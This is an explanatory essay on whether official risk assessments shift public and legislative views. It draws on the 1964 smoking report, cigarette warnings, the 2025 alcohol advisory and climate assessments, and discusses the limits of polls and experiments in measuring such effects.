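# Do official risk assessments change public and legislative views of technology?

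## What official risk assessments are, and how their effect can be measured

An official risk assessment is a report by a government or an intergovernmental body, or by experts working for one, on how likely and how serious a harm is. Governments have published them on tobacco, nuclear power, mobile phones, genetically modified food and, since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, publishes them on the climate. People who call for these assessments often expect them to change what the public believes and, through the public, what legislators do. It is hard to tell whether they do, partly because many other things affect opinion around the time a report comes out, and partly because polls measure opinion rather coarsely.

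A national risk register is a government's published assessment of the main emergencies the country could face, with the likelihood and impact of each. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of an internal assessment. It is meant for people who plan for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary organisations, while a separate website advises households. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method and explains the scoring. For each hazard, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding extreme variants. They score it from 1 to 5 for how likely it is in the next five years, and again for the damage it would do to health, health care, the economy and society. A high impact score for a pandemic therefore describes how bad one could plausibly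 be, though a reader could easily take it as a forecast of the next one.

Other assessments concern a single decision or product. In a regulatory impact assessment, officials estimate the costs, benefits and risks of a rule before they make it. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and reports on their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

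Official risk assessments are easy to confuse with three other kinds of document. An official warning is a short public message about a danger, based on an assessment, such as the label on a cigarette packet. A company's own disclosure comes from the firm that profits from the product. American securities law, for instance, makes listed companies describe their main risks in their annual reports. A campaigner's report comes from a group that wants a particular outcome, such as Greenpeace's 2006 account of Chernobyl's health toll. Readers may discount the firm because it wants to sell and the campaigner because it wants to alarm, and they may suspect a government's motives too.

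### From publication to a vote

For an assessment to change a law by way of public opinion, quite a lot has to happen:

1. Coverage: journalists report the assessment.
2. Awareness: people come across the coverage and take in the main point.
3. Belief: they change what they hold to be true about the risk, for example that smoking causes lung cancer.
4. Concern: they say they are more worried about it.
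5. Salience: the issue becomes more important to them compared with other issues.
6. Policy support: they favour a specific measure against the risk.
7. Legislators' positions: members of the legislature speak for the measure or put their names to a bill.
8. Roll-call votes: members vote for it, in a vote that records each member's choice.

Persuasion researchers have long described chains like this. The social psychologist William McGuire divided the processing of a persuasive message into twelve steps, starting with exposure to it, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication. Politics doesn't always follow the order, since a legislator can read a report that no voter has heard of.

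The main difficulty is that people drop out at every step between a report's publication and a change in views. The losses can start early, as they did with a 2007 report on the finances of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, which set off the first "funding warning" in the programme's history. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, counted 54 newspaper and television stories about the report over five weeks. Nearly all of them appeared in a single week, when the news was also full of Boris Yeltsin's death and a row over the firing of US attorneys. That was still twice the coverage of the month's unemployment figures. In one of their two surveys, the share of respondents who knew that Medicare would run short of money before Social Security, the state pension, was 47% before the report and 45% afterwards.

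Even when a message changes people's view of what experts think, it tends to have less effect on their own beliefs and on their support for policy. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Their own beliefs about climate change rose by 0.06 to 0.10, and their worry by 0.05, which is small enough that it could be chance. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. In an earlier American experiment, however, reported in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, a higher estimate of scientific agreement raised belief and worry,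 and those in turn went with more support for action. The two results can both be right if the effect on policy support is real but very weak. But the evidence for the "gateway" argument is weakest for the last step, from belief and worry to support for action, because the researchers randomised who saw the message and not who came to believe it.

People can rationally change their beliefs about a risk without changing their policy views or behavior. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, found that giving people precise figures on what climate scientists think raised belief in human-caused warming by 5 points. The figures did not detectably change people's views on whether policy could wait, or how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to an energy-saving charity. One explanation they offer is that people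 look to climate scientists for facts about the climate, but policy also involves costs and ethics, on which scientists have no special authority.

Concern can also be widespread without being salient, as it is with AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Three months earlier, in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of voters had named AI as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country, compared with 46% who named the cost of living. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not place AI among their top two issues.

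Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from a field experiment that most state legislators do not care to learn what the public thinks, and misjudge it as a result. Even when legislators do change their minds, legislation may change little. PoliSciData's *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* summarises two experiments by the political scientist Adam Zelizer, with roughly the results given in its title.

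### What polls can miss

The obvious way to look for an effect is a before-and-after study, in which researchers poll people before the report comes out and again afterwards. Its main weakness is that it can't separate the report's effect from the effects of whatever else happened between the polls. A politician or party may have sent an elite cue, a signal to followers about what to think of the issue, such as a minister's speech about the report. There may also have been a focusing event, a sudden and visible accident or attack that puts a risk on the political agenda.

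The measured effect also depends on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard, and the median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. That is a big shift, but these people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and had just sat through it, so the result gives little idea of how a report would affect people who did not attend.

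The less obvious weakness is arithmetic. Suppose a government publishes a report on some technology and 30% of adults hear of it. Among them, the share who think the technology dangerous rises by 5 points, and nobody else budges. National opinion has then moved by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points. A polling firm interviewed 2,000 people before publication and interviews a fresh 2,000 after it. If opinion is split about evenly, the margin of error of one such poll, at the usual 95% level, is

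1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 2.2 points,

which is also the margin printed on a real poll of this size, the Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026). The difference between two polls carries the error of both, so its margin is √2 times larger, or about 3 points. The true shift is half that. Two polls like these would find a statistically significant change only about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the firm would need to interview some 17,000 people each time.

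Real polls often have a larger margin of error than the formula gives, because pollsters weight answers to make the sample resemble the population, and weighting makes estimates less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults. The formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for a sample of that size, but the margin after weighting is 3.5 points. The centre repeated some of the questions a few months later with 1,320 people, in its *AI W38 Topline* (2026). If we treat the two samples as independent, a change between them would have to reach about 5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

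So there may be an effect even when a poll doesn't detect one. Even a 1.5-point change is not trivial, since it represents about four million adults in the United States. A null result is stronger evidence against an effect of a given size if the study was likely to detect an effect that large. Barabas and Jerit made three comparisons of beliefs before and after real government announcements and found no detectable change in any. If the true effects had been as large as those in their parallel survey experiments, the comparisons would have had a 54%, 38% and 40% chance of detecting them. The chance of missing all three would then have been 0.46 × 0.62 × 0.60, or 17%. The three null results are therefore decent evidence against effects of that size, but much weaker evidence against smaller ones.

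A time series, which tracks the same question over many polls, helps with some of this because it shows how much the numbers vary without any report. In the Napolitan News Service polls, the share of voters who named the economy as the most important issue rose from 23% to 29% in about a week in February 2026. If an economic report had come out between those two polls, someone who saw only them might have credited it with the rise. But in a long series, slow effects look just like trends. American smoking fell for decades after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, but taxes and advertising bans arrived in the same decades. Rising concern can also lead a government to commission a report in the first place.

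### Comparing people, and asking them

Researchers can instead compare people who have heard of a report with people who haven't, but people choose what to read, so the two groups may already differ in their views. Deryugina and Shurchkov note that people who underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change are also less likely to support climate policies. Learning about the consensus may make people favour action, or worried people may be more likely to read about the science. In their own experiment, the information did not change policy views, which is evidence against the first explanation. It is also hard to measure who has heard of a report, because respondents' memories are unreliable. *Manipulated vs. Measured* (Jerit, Barabas and colleagues, 2015) describes decades of struggle over how to measure media exposure.

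Asking people whether a report changed their minds, as pollsters often do, gives almost no reliable evidence of whether it did. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) gave participants a short description of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota who faced an allegation of sexual harassment. When asked about the allegation's effect, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to vote for him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But a randomised comparison with participants who never saw the allegation showed that it hardly changed Democrats' support, presumably because they were never going to vote for him, and lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a seven-point scale.

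People asked how their view changed seem to report what their view is instead. When Graham and Coppock let participants state their opinion first, the share claiming any change fell by 10 percentage points. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, answers to the "did this change your mind" question showed the opposite direction of change from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. Asking people to state their view and then imagine what it would have been without the information gave the wrong direction in 3 of 20, though this still only measures what people believe about themselves. A poll that asks whether a government report on AI made respondents more worried will mostly measure whether they were already worried.

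### Experiments and citation counts

Survey experiments avoid these problems by showing randomly chosen respondents different messages and comparing their answers. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. However, everyone in the treatment group gets the message, and no other news competes with it. Barabas and Jerit measured how much this matters by running survey experiments on the same facts as the Medicare report. Reading a short paragraph raised the share who thought Medicare was in crisis from 29% to 40%. Around the real announcement, the figure stayed at 29%. Respondents whose main news source had carried the facts did learn some of them, but even their beliefs did not detectably change. Neither Medicare nor the second case, a new citizenship test, concerns a technology, but there is no obvious reason a technical report would get noticed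 more easily.

Most survey experiments also measure opinion minutes after the message. When Deryugina and Shurchkov surveyed their respondents again six months later, the effects on belief were about half their original size and no longer statistically significant. Only 747 of the 1,300 respondents completed the second survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting effects that small, they would have needed about 2,600 people for one of the two main beliefs and 5,200 for the other, so it remains unclear whether the effects last.

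Field experiments can randomise which legislators receive information. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) gave research on pending bills to randomly chosen state legislators, and cosponsorship rose 60% above its usual rate. On one bill the research was critical, and support fell, including in roll-call votes. But legislators talk to each other, and in related work by Zelizer, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the office mates of briefed legislators also changed their behaviour. Such spillover contaminates the comparison group and usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. A briefing prepared for a legislator is also a much stronger intervention than a long document on a government website.

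Counting citations in speeches and official papers takes less work, but a citation shows only that someone found a document useful to mention. In February 2026 a British member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This exchange would count as influence, though neither of them changed position. Counting citations also misses the influence of an assessment that an official acts on but never cites.

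People disagree about what official assessments do, partly because the tools for measuring their effects are so blunt. One view is that official findings slowly change minds, and that policy follows. Another is that politicians and events change minds and policy, through elite cues and focusing events, while reports mostly go unread. A third is that public opinion matters little to the effect of assessments, because they act through institutions and through legal triggers, which are rules that require someone to act or give reasons once officials have made a finding.

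## The view that official findings change minds: smoking, alcohol and health warnings

People who think official findings change minds argue that most people cannot judge whether a product is dangerous, and that the firms selling it have reason to keep the question open. A government can bring together experts whom neither side suspects of bias, have them read all the evidence and publish their verdict. If the verdict is clear and gets enough attention, more people will believe it. Some will then change what they do, and legislators will find it easier to pass laws that a better-informed public accepts.

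The argument requires only that fewer people smoke than would have without the official finding. The Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*, a history written for people who work on obesity, calls it naive to have believed the stronger claim that children would not start smoking, and adults would quit, once they knew the hazards.

In a 1954 Gallup poll, 83% of Americans had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% thought it did, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). Roughly half of those who had the information therefore did not accept it. They had some reason not to, because the big tobacco companies had agreed on a joint strategy in December 1953 and set up a research body, whose first head publicly cast doubt on the evidence. Even in 1966, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link with cancer was "not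 yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The best argument for an official assessment may therefore be that it can settle a question the public has heard argued both ways, rather than that it tells people something new.

### The 1964 report

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published the most famous attempt to settle such a question, a report on smoking. An earlier Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, had already reached its main conclusion in 1957, when he declared that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. But Burney published his statements in medical journals and sent them to state health officers and the American Medical Association, and few other people noticed.

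His successor, Luther Terry, took much more care over who would reach the verdict and how the public would hear of it. At President Kennedy's request, he started in 1962 with a list of about 150 eminent doctors and scientists. Any name could be struck off, for any reason, by medical associations, health charities, several government agencies or the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby. Terry also ruled out anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. One of the ten people he chose, a Harvard chemist, smoked four packs a day, and smoke filled the room during meetings, according to a radio report, WAMC's *50 Years After Landmark Warning, 8 Million Fewer Smoking Deaths* (2014). The committee worked in secret, and Terry himself did not learn the report's details until it was at the printer's.

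The committee reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles. It concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the evidence for women, though more limited, suggested the same. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the committee estimated that average smokers had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. It was too cautious about nicotine, calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and a later Surgeon General reversed that judgement in 1988. The committee also wrote that smoking warranted "appropriate remedial action" but did not name any. Terry had planned a second phase to recommend policies, but it never fully developed.

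He released the report on a Saturday, partly to spare the stock market and partly to get into the Sunday papers. About 200 reporters had an hour to study it before they could ask questions, and none could leave until the end. The story led the news across the country. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 44% of Americans believed smoking caused cancer. By 1968 the figure was 78%.

Regulators moved faster than the public. Eleven days after the release, the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress pre-empted it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required every packet to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". This wording was much weaker than the committee's finding. The warning appeared in small print on one side panel, as *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning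 Labels* describes, and advertisements did not have to carry it. The act also barred the commission from introducing new rules on cigarette advertising for four years, which helps explain why the industry accepted it. A second act, in 1969, banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 1971.

In a 1966 Harris poll, taken after the first act had passed, only 40% of Americans called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. Congress had acted before most of the public was convinced. This is a problem for the last step of the argument, that findings change laws by first changing public opinion.

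### How much the report can claim

The report may not explain all of the rise from 44% to 78%, because the two polls were ten years apart and Americans heard a lot about smoking in between. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, the British doctors' body, published its own report blaming cigarettes for lung cancer. It sold 30,000 copies in America within weeks, according to the college's *Smoke signals*. The figures also depend on the wording. In the 1966 Harris poll, another 27% called smoking a minor cause of lung cancer, which brings the share who accepted some link to 67%, and a third thought science had not settled the matter. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report puts the share who believed that smoking causes lung cancer at about 70% in the 1970s, lower than Gallup's 78% for cancer in general in 1968. Belief probably rose by roughly 25 to 35 points from the late 1950s to about 1970,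 but these polls can't show how much of that came after January 1964.

People were worried about smoking before Terry's press conference. Cigarette consumption per adult dipped in 1953 and 1954, when the press first widely covered the cancer studies. Filter cigarettes, which manufacturers advertised as removing the harmful parts of smoke, grew from 1% of the market in 1952 to 38% in 1957. The share of doctors who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% by 1964. Doctors were better placed than anyone to read the studies, and they quit earlier than everyone else. This is in one way strong evidence that information changes behavior, but most of the fall in their smoking happened before the official report.

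Smokers' behaviour is easier to date than their beliefs, because manufacturers pay tax on every cigarette they ship. U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare?* (1965) reports that they shipped 29.2 billion in February 1964, about 23% fewer than a year earlier. Shops running down their stock probably accounted for some of the drop, since sales fell by only 10% at a Chicago chain and 12% at a Dallas chain. By the end of March, shipments were only 4% down. The total for 1964 was 3% below the record set in 1963, and 1965 and 1966 set new records, according to the magazine American Heritage. British smokers had also cut back sharply after the 1962 report, then smoked more than ever the following year.

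American cigarette consumption per adult peaked at about 4,400 a year in the early 1960s and went up and down until the early 1970s. It has fallen in every year since 1973 for which there are figures, reaching about 1,200 in 2012. If the report caused that decline, it did so after a delay of nearly ten years.

*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews economists' attempts to separate the effect of the 1964 report from everything else. Most of the studies found that a big event such as the 1964 report cut consumption by about 3 to 8% in the year it happened, and many of the researchers thought that smoking soon returned to its old level. Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, fitted a model of demand to data from before 1964, projected it forward as if nobody had campaigned against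 smoking, and compared the projection with what people actually smoked. Major events cut annual consumption by 4 to 5% for a short time. But Warner estimated that without all the publicity and policy since 1964, Americans would have smoked 20 to 30% more in 1975 than they did. Warner's later analysis put the figure for 1987 at 79 to 89%.

These estimates give a rough ceiling for the report's direct effect. If the 4 to 5% drop in 1964 had been permanent, it would account for about a fifth of the gap between actual and projected consumption in 1975 and about a tenth in 1987. Warner thought the drop wore off, in which case the report's direct share of the gap in later years is close to zero.

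Even that may overstate the report's effect, because this kind of projection attributes to the campaign any fall in smoking after 1964 caused by factors the model leaves out. In *Information, addiction, and 'bad choices'*, Sloan, Smith and Taylor (2022) used annual data for the whole twentieth century and found that the effects of particular information events disappeared, and that demand for cigarettes had begun to change before most people had heard anything about the health effects.

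National totals can hide an effect if some people respond and others don't. Aizer and Stroud (2010), in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, used records of about 50,000 pregnant women who attended twelve American hospitals between 1959 and 1966. Before the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, women who had not finished high school were about 5 points more likely to smoke than those who had. By 1966 the gap was closer to 10 points. The better-educated women had cut down at once while the others smoked more, so the total number of cigarettes barely changed. Blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed the same pattern, so educated women weren't just hiding the habit. When Aizer and Stroud followed the same women from one pregnancy to the next, both groups became slightly less likely to smoke after the report, but the high-school graduates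 cut their daily cigarettes by twice as much.

The British report of 1962 had a similar effect. James found in *Smoking, Information and Education* that smoking fell among people with more schooling. People who owned a television, and so had more chance of hearing the news, responded no more than people who didn't. That suggests people with less schooling were held back less by a lack of information than by difficulty using or believing it, so publishing more facts may not do much for them.

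The report's effect also depends on how much people would have smoked without it. American women smoked at about the same rate from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, but their smoking had been rising fast since the Second World War, as men's had two or three decades earlier. In work that the 1989 chapter describes, Warner and a colleague argued that women's smoking would have kept rising without the report, so holding steady was a large response. Their estimate of how far it would have risen rests on many assumptions, as they admitted, but the basic point is a good one.

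The clearest effect on smoking in the 1960s came from repeated antismoking broadcasts rather than from a report. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must give free airtime to the opposing view. The three main networks broadcast 1,300 antismoking messages in 1968 alone. Consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, then rose again after the ban on cigarette advertising ended the stations' obligation. Estimates of how much the messages reduced consumption range from nothing to 14%, and most studies find some reduction.

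It is fair to credit the report with a sharp but mostly brief drop in smoking, a longer-lasting drop among educated people, and an unknown part of the rise in belief that smoking is harmful. It deserves more credit for the first federal law, because the Federal Trade Commission acted so soon after the report came out. Banzhaf's petition would probably also have been harder to win without it. But the 8 million prevented deaths in WAMC's headline resulted from fifty years of taxes, advertising bans, smoking bans and further reports, and no one has shown that the first report alone would have prevented more than a small fraction of them.

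### Warnings on every packet

By the 1990s about 90% of Americans believed that smoking causes lung cancer. A modern experiment on cigarette warnings therefore tests whether repeatedly reminding people of a danger they already accept helps, not whether one official report can persuade them of it.

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to one of two kinds of warning label for four weeks. The smokers brought in their cigarettes each week and staff stuck the labels on. Half the smokers got one of the existing text warnings on the side of the packet. The other half got a new warning, with a picture of a harm from smoking, across the top half of the front and back. In the picture group 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the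 text group, which is a big difference for a change of label. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week, or about one extra person for every 53 smokers given the picture warnings. The smokers reported their own quitting, and a week without cigarettes doesn't show that someone has given up for good.

The pictures don't seem to have worked by changing what smokers believed. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how likely smoking was to harm them. The pictures did make people more afraid, and led them to think and talk more about the harms and about quitting. The systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* reports that, in a later analysis of the same trial, the pictures changed almost no measures of belief or attitude. These findings support the use of official warnings, but not the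 theory that they work by supplying missing facts.

The effect on behaviour is also uncertain. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-month trial with daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic labels made them think more about quitting, but they did not quit more often or smoke less. Perhaps the labels mainly affect people who are already close to trying to quit. Warnings can also lose some of their effect over time. The same review includes a study of four countries in which smokers gradually responded less to both graphic and text warnings.

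### The 2025 advisory on alcohol

Alcohol is a better test of a single official warning, because most Americans did not know that it raises the risk of cancer. Drug Policy Facts' *Limited Public Awareness of Alcohol's Cancer Risk* quotes the Surgeon General's advisory, which reports that 45% of Americans surveyed in 2019 recognised alcohol as a risk factor, compared with 89% for tobacco. Awareness had not increased much in nearly two decades, even though the evidence had improved.

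The Surgeon General at the time, Vivek Murthy, issued that advisory on 3 January 2025. He linked alcohol to at least seven types of cancer and called for new warning labels on alcoholic drinks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Awareness Grows of Cancer Risk From Alcohol Consumption* (2025) reports surveys from before and after the advisory. In September 2024, 40% of adults said that regular drinking raises the chance of later developing cancer. About a month after the advisory, 56% did, and the share who were not sure had dropped from 40% to 26%. The 16-point rise is far more than sampling error would produce. The centre's *Awareness of Alcohol-Cancer Link Holds Steady* (2026) shows that the rise lasted, with the figure statistically unchanged at 53% in February 2026.

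This is about as good as before-and-after evidence gets, but the advisory probably did not cause the whole increase. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had published a report on moderate drinking in December 2024, and federal health agencies published another on 14 January. In the February 2025 survey, 48% of people had heard of at least one report on alcohol and health, and 46% of those, or about 22% of adults, said it was the Surgeon General's. If 40% of that group already knew about the cancer risk, as in the general population, then people who learned of it from the advisory could account for at most 13 points of the increase. The rest must have come from other coverage or from people who had forgotten their source, of whom there were probably many. Most respondents had also been on the centre's panel since 2021, so a question about alcohol in September may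 have made some of them more alert to the news in January.

There is much less evidence that people reduced their drinking. Among those who had heard of a report, 29% said it made them less likely to accept a drink, 61% said it made no difference and 9% said it made them more likely to. Answers like these are poor evidence of a real change, for the reasons Graham and Coppock's experiments showed.

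Official policy then moved away from the advisory. An advisory doesn't require anyone to act, and Murthy left office with the Biden administration later the same month. The federal dietary guidelines for 2020 to 2025 had warned that alcohol increases the risk of cancer, in some cases even at less than one drink a day. The new guidelines, published in January 2026, advise people to limit alcohol but don't mention cancer. The centre's February 2026 account describes the labels only as something the advisory had called for. The public had learned that alcohol increases the risk of cancer, and seems to have remembered it for at least a month after the guidelines dropped the warning, but this didn't lead to a stricter guideline.

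### Why smoking was a favourable case

People who want official reports to change opinion on a new technology often cite the 1964 report as a precedent. That report faced serious obstacles, including a rich industry that disputed the evidence and a product that is very hard to give up. But in other ways smoking was unusually well suited to an official warning. The committee had to judge one product, and its main finding was that the product causes a widely feared disease. Social media, on which Murthy also issued an advisory, is much less clearly defined. A smoker who believed the report could also act on it immediately, without waiting for a law or for other people to cooperate. Someone who accepts a climate assessment can do little alone, since one person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate.

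The 1965 act called for an annual report to Congress on smoking, and by 2006 the responsible office had produced 29 reports, according to *History of the Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health*, a page by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 1986 report concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Between 1985 and 1988, the number of American communities with laws against smoking in public nearly quadrupled, to more than 300. But many people wanted such limits before any Surgeon General had spoken about harm to non-smokers. In 1970, 58% of men and 72% of women who had never smoked wanted smoking allowed in fewer public places, many of them simply because they found it annoying.

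## The view that politicians and events move opinion, not reports: climate assessments

People who doubt that official reports change minds usually point to climate change. The IPCC has published six full assessments since 1990, and scientists have become steadily more certain that humans are warming the planet. But Gallup figures cited in *Americans Are Concerned About Climate Change—but They Should Be Afraid* (Hertsgaard, 2025) show that 40% of Americans were greatly worried about climate change in 2025, the same share as in 2000. In between, the share was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters. Steadily accumulating evidence can't by itself explain these swings.

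Most people never read an assessment. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, argues that people save effort on such a technical question by taking their view from politicians and media they already trust. The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of this theory in a 1992 book. People who follow politics hear more of what politicians say, and they mostly accept it when it comes from their own side. Attentive people in both parties therefore move towards the same position when leading politicians agree, but move apart when the politicians disagree, while everyone else hardly moves. Journalists add to the effect by covering what politicians are fighting about.

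McCright and Dunlap (2011) found in ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 that education went with more concern about warming among Democrats, but that the link was weaker or even reversed among Republicans. The view that politicians move opinion predicts this difference, because educated Republicans presumably hear more of the science but also more of what Republican politicians think of it. If ignorance were the main obstacle, educated people in both parties should be closer to the scientists.

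The history also fits this view. In 1970 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against. In 1990 the House passed another set by 401 votes to 25, and Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the bill. Conservatives later campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and attacked the science as well as the cost, as Guber describes. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, brought a snowball into the Senate chamber to cast doubt on global warming.

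Voters divided as well. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) reports Gallup polling from 1989, the year before the first IPCC assessment, in which 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. As more assessments came out, the gap grew to 27 points by 2001 and 44 by 2016, when 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were worried. Some of this may be people changing parties rather than changing their minds, since a Republican who cared a lot about the climate had good reason to leave. It's still hard to see how the reports alone could have produced the gap.

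### Nine years of American concern

The study people cite most often for this view is Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. Pollsters ask about climate change irregularly and in different words, so the researchers built a single index of concern from 14 questions that six polling organisations had asked in 74 surveys of 84,086 people in total. They combined the answers using a method developed by the political scientist James Stimson. The index covers every quarter from 2002 to 2010 and corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat.

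*Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a press release from Ohio State University, reports that the index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, then climbed to about 53 in 2007. It was back below 45 by the end of 2008 and stayed low apart from a brief rise in the spring of 2009.

Brulle and colleagues tested five explanations for these movements: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and elite cues. They also allowed for the economy, the oil price and American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their measures, reproduced in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), were mostly counts. For scientific information, they counted articles on climate change in the journal Science and stories in 15 popular science magazines, and recorded when major assessments came out. For elite cues, they used press statements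 by Democrats and Republicans in Congress, votes on climate bills, and the number of congressional hearings.

The full analysis accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in concern. Politicians' actions had the strongest effects: concern rose when congressional Democrats called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. The economy had the next strongest effect. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed what politicians said and how the economy was doing. Weather had no effect, and scientific information had a "minimal" effect.

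Brulle said in a television interview that there was no statistical relationship between providing information and public concern. But in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) reported that major scientific reports and popular science articles had a slight effect, and that only routine research had none. The study is therefore evidence that assessments have little effect on public concern compared with politicians, and weak evidence that they have some effect.

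There are good reasons to be cautious about both halves of that result. The IPCC published only one full assessment in those nine years, in several parts during 2007. The measure of major assessments therefore recorded one in only a few quarters, most of them in the year concern peaked. No statistical method can separate the effect of the 2007 assessment from the effects of other events that year with much confidence.

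It's also unclear what caused what. Politicians may talk about the climate more because voters are already worried, or because a report has come out. If the 2007 assessment led Democrats to call for action, and their speeches then raised concern, the analysis would attribute the increase to the speeches and none of it to the report, even though the report prompted the speeches.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* also discloses a technical problem in a footnote. Concern in one quarter depends partly on concern in the quarter before, so a common check is to add the previous quarter's figure to the analysis. When the researchers did this, all their explanations lost statistical significance, including elite cues. They argue that the check is misleading for data like theirs because it can absorb real effects, and they cite methodologists who agree. They may well be right, but if the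 check is valid, it casts as much doubt on the finding about politicians as on the finding about science.

The timing of the fall in concern is the best reason to believe the result anyway. Concern rose in 2006 and 2007, when prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate legislation, and fell as Republicans turned against the legislation. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change*, the share of Republicans who said there was solid evidence of warming fell from 62% in 2007 to 35% in October 2009. No scientific report from those two years contained anything that could explain such a large drop. The recession explains some of it, but should have affected Democrats too.

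An Inconvenient Truth, the 2006 film about climate change presented by former vice president Al Gore, is harder to classify. Brulle and colleagues counted it as advocacy and found that it raised concern strongly but briefly. They think it did so through the enormous press coverage rather than through the people who bought tickets. But the film consisted largely of scientific information, delivered by a famous politician. Someone who believes in reports could fairly argue that it shows the same facts can raise concern once people hear them.

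### The same question, party by party

Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the analysis to 2013. They again found that elite cues affected public concern, but this time reported no effect of scientific information. Weather had no effect in the earlier study but did in this one. Since three more years of data reversed one finding, the others deserve some caution too.

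*The great divide* used 145 polls to measure concern about climate change separately among Democrats and Republicans from 2001 to 2014. It has the most direct test of official reports, because it checked whether concern rose in quarters when a major report came out from the IPCC or the US National Climate Assessment, a federal assessment of how warming affects the country. Concern did not rise in those quarters in either party. The standardised effect was 0.05 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, where 1 would mean that concern moved exactly in step with the reports.

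Because the study covers only 54 quarters, each of these estimates has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way. The true effect on Democrats could be as high as 0.3, which is still well short of the 0.59 that Carmichael and colleagues found for climate coverage in the New York Times. The study therefore rules out a large jump in concern when reports appear, but not a modest one, and it would mostly miss an effect that built up slowly over years. Stories in popular science magazines were associated with higher concern among Democrats, at 0.42, but not among Republicans. The researchers suggest that ordinary readers can't easily digest the reports and depend on magazines to explain them. If so, some of the effect attributed to the magazines may have come from the reports.

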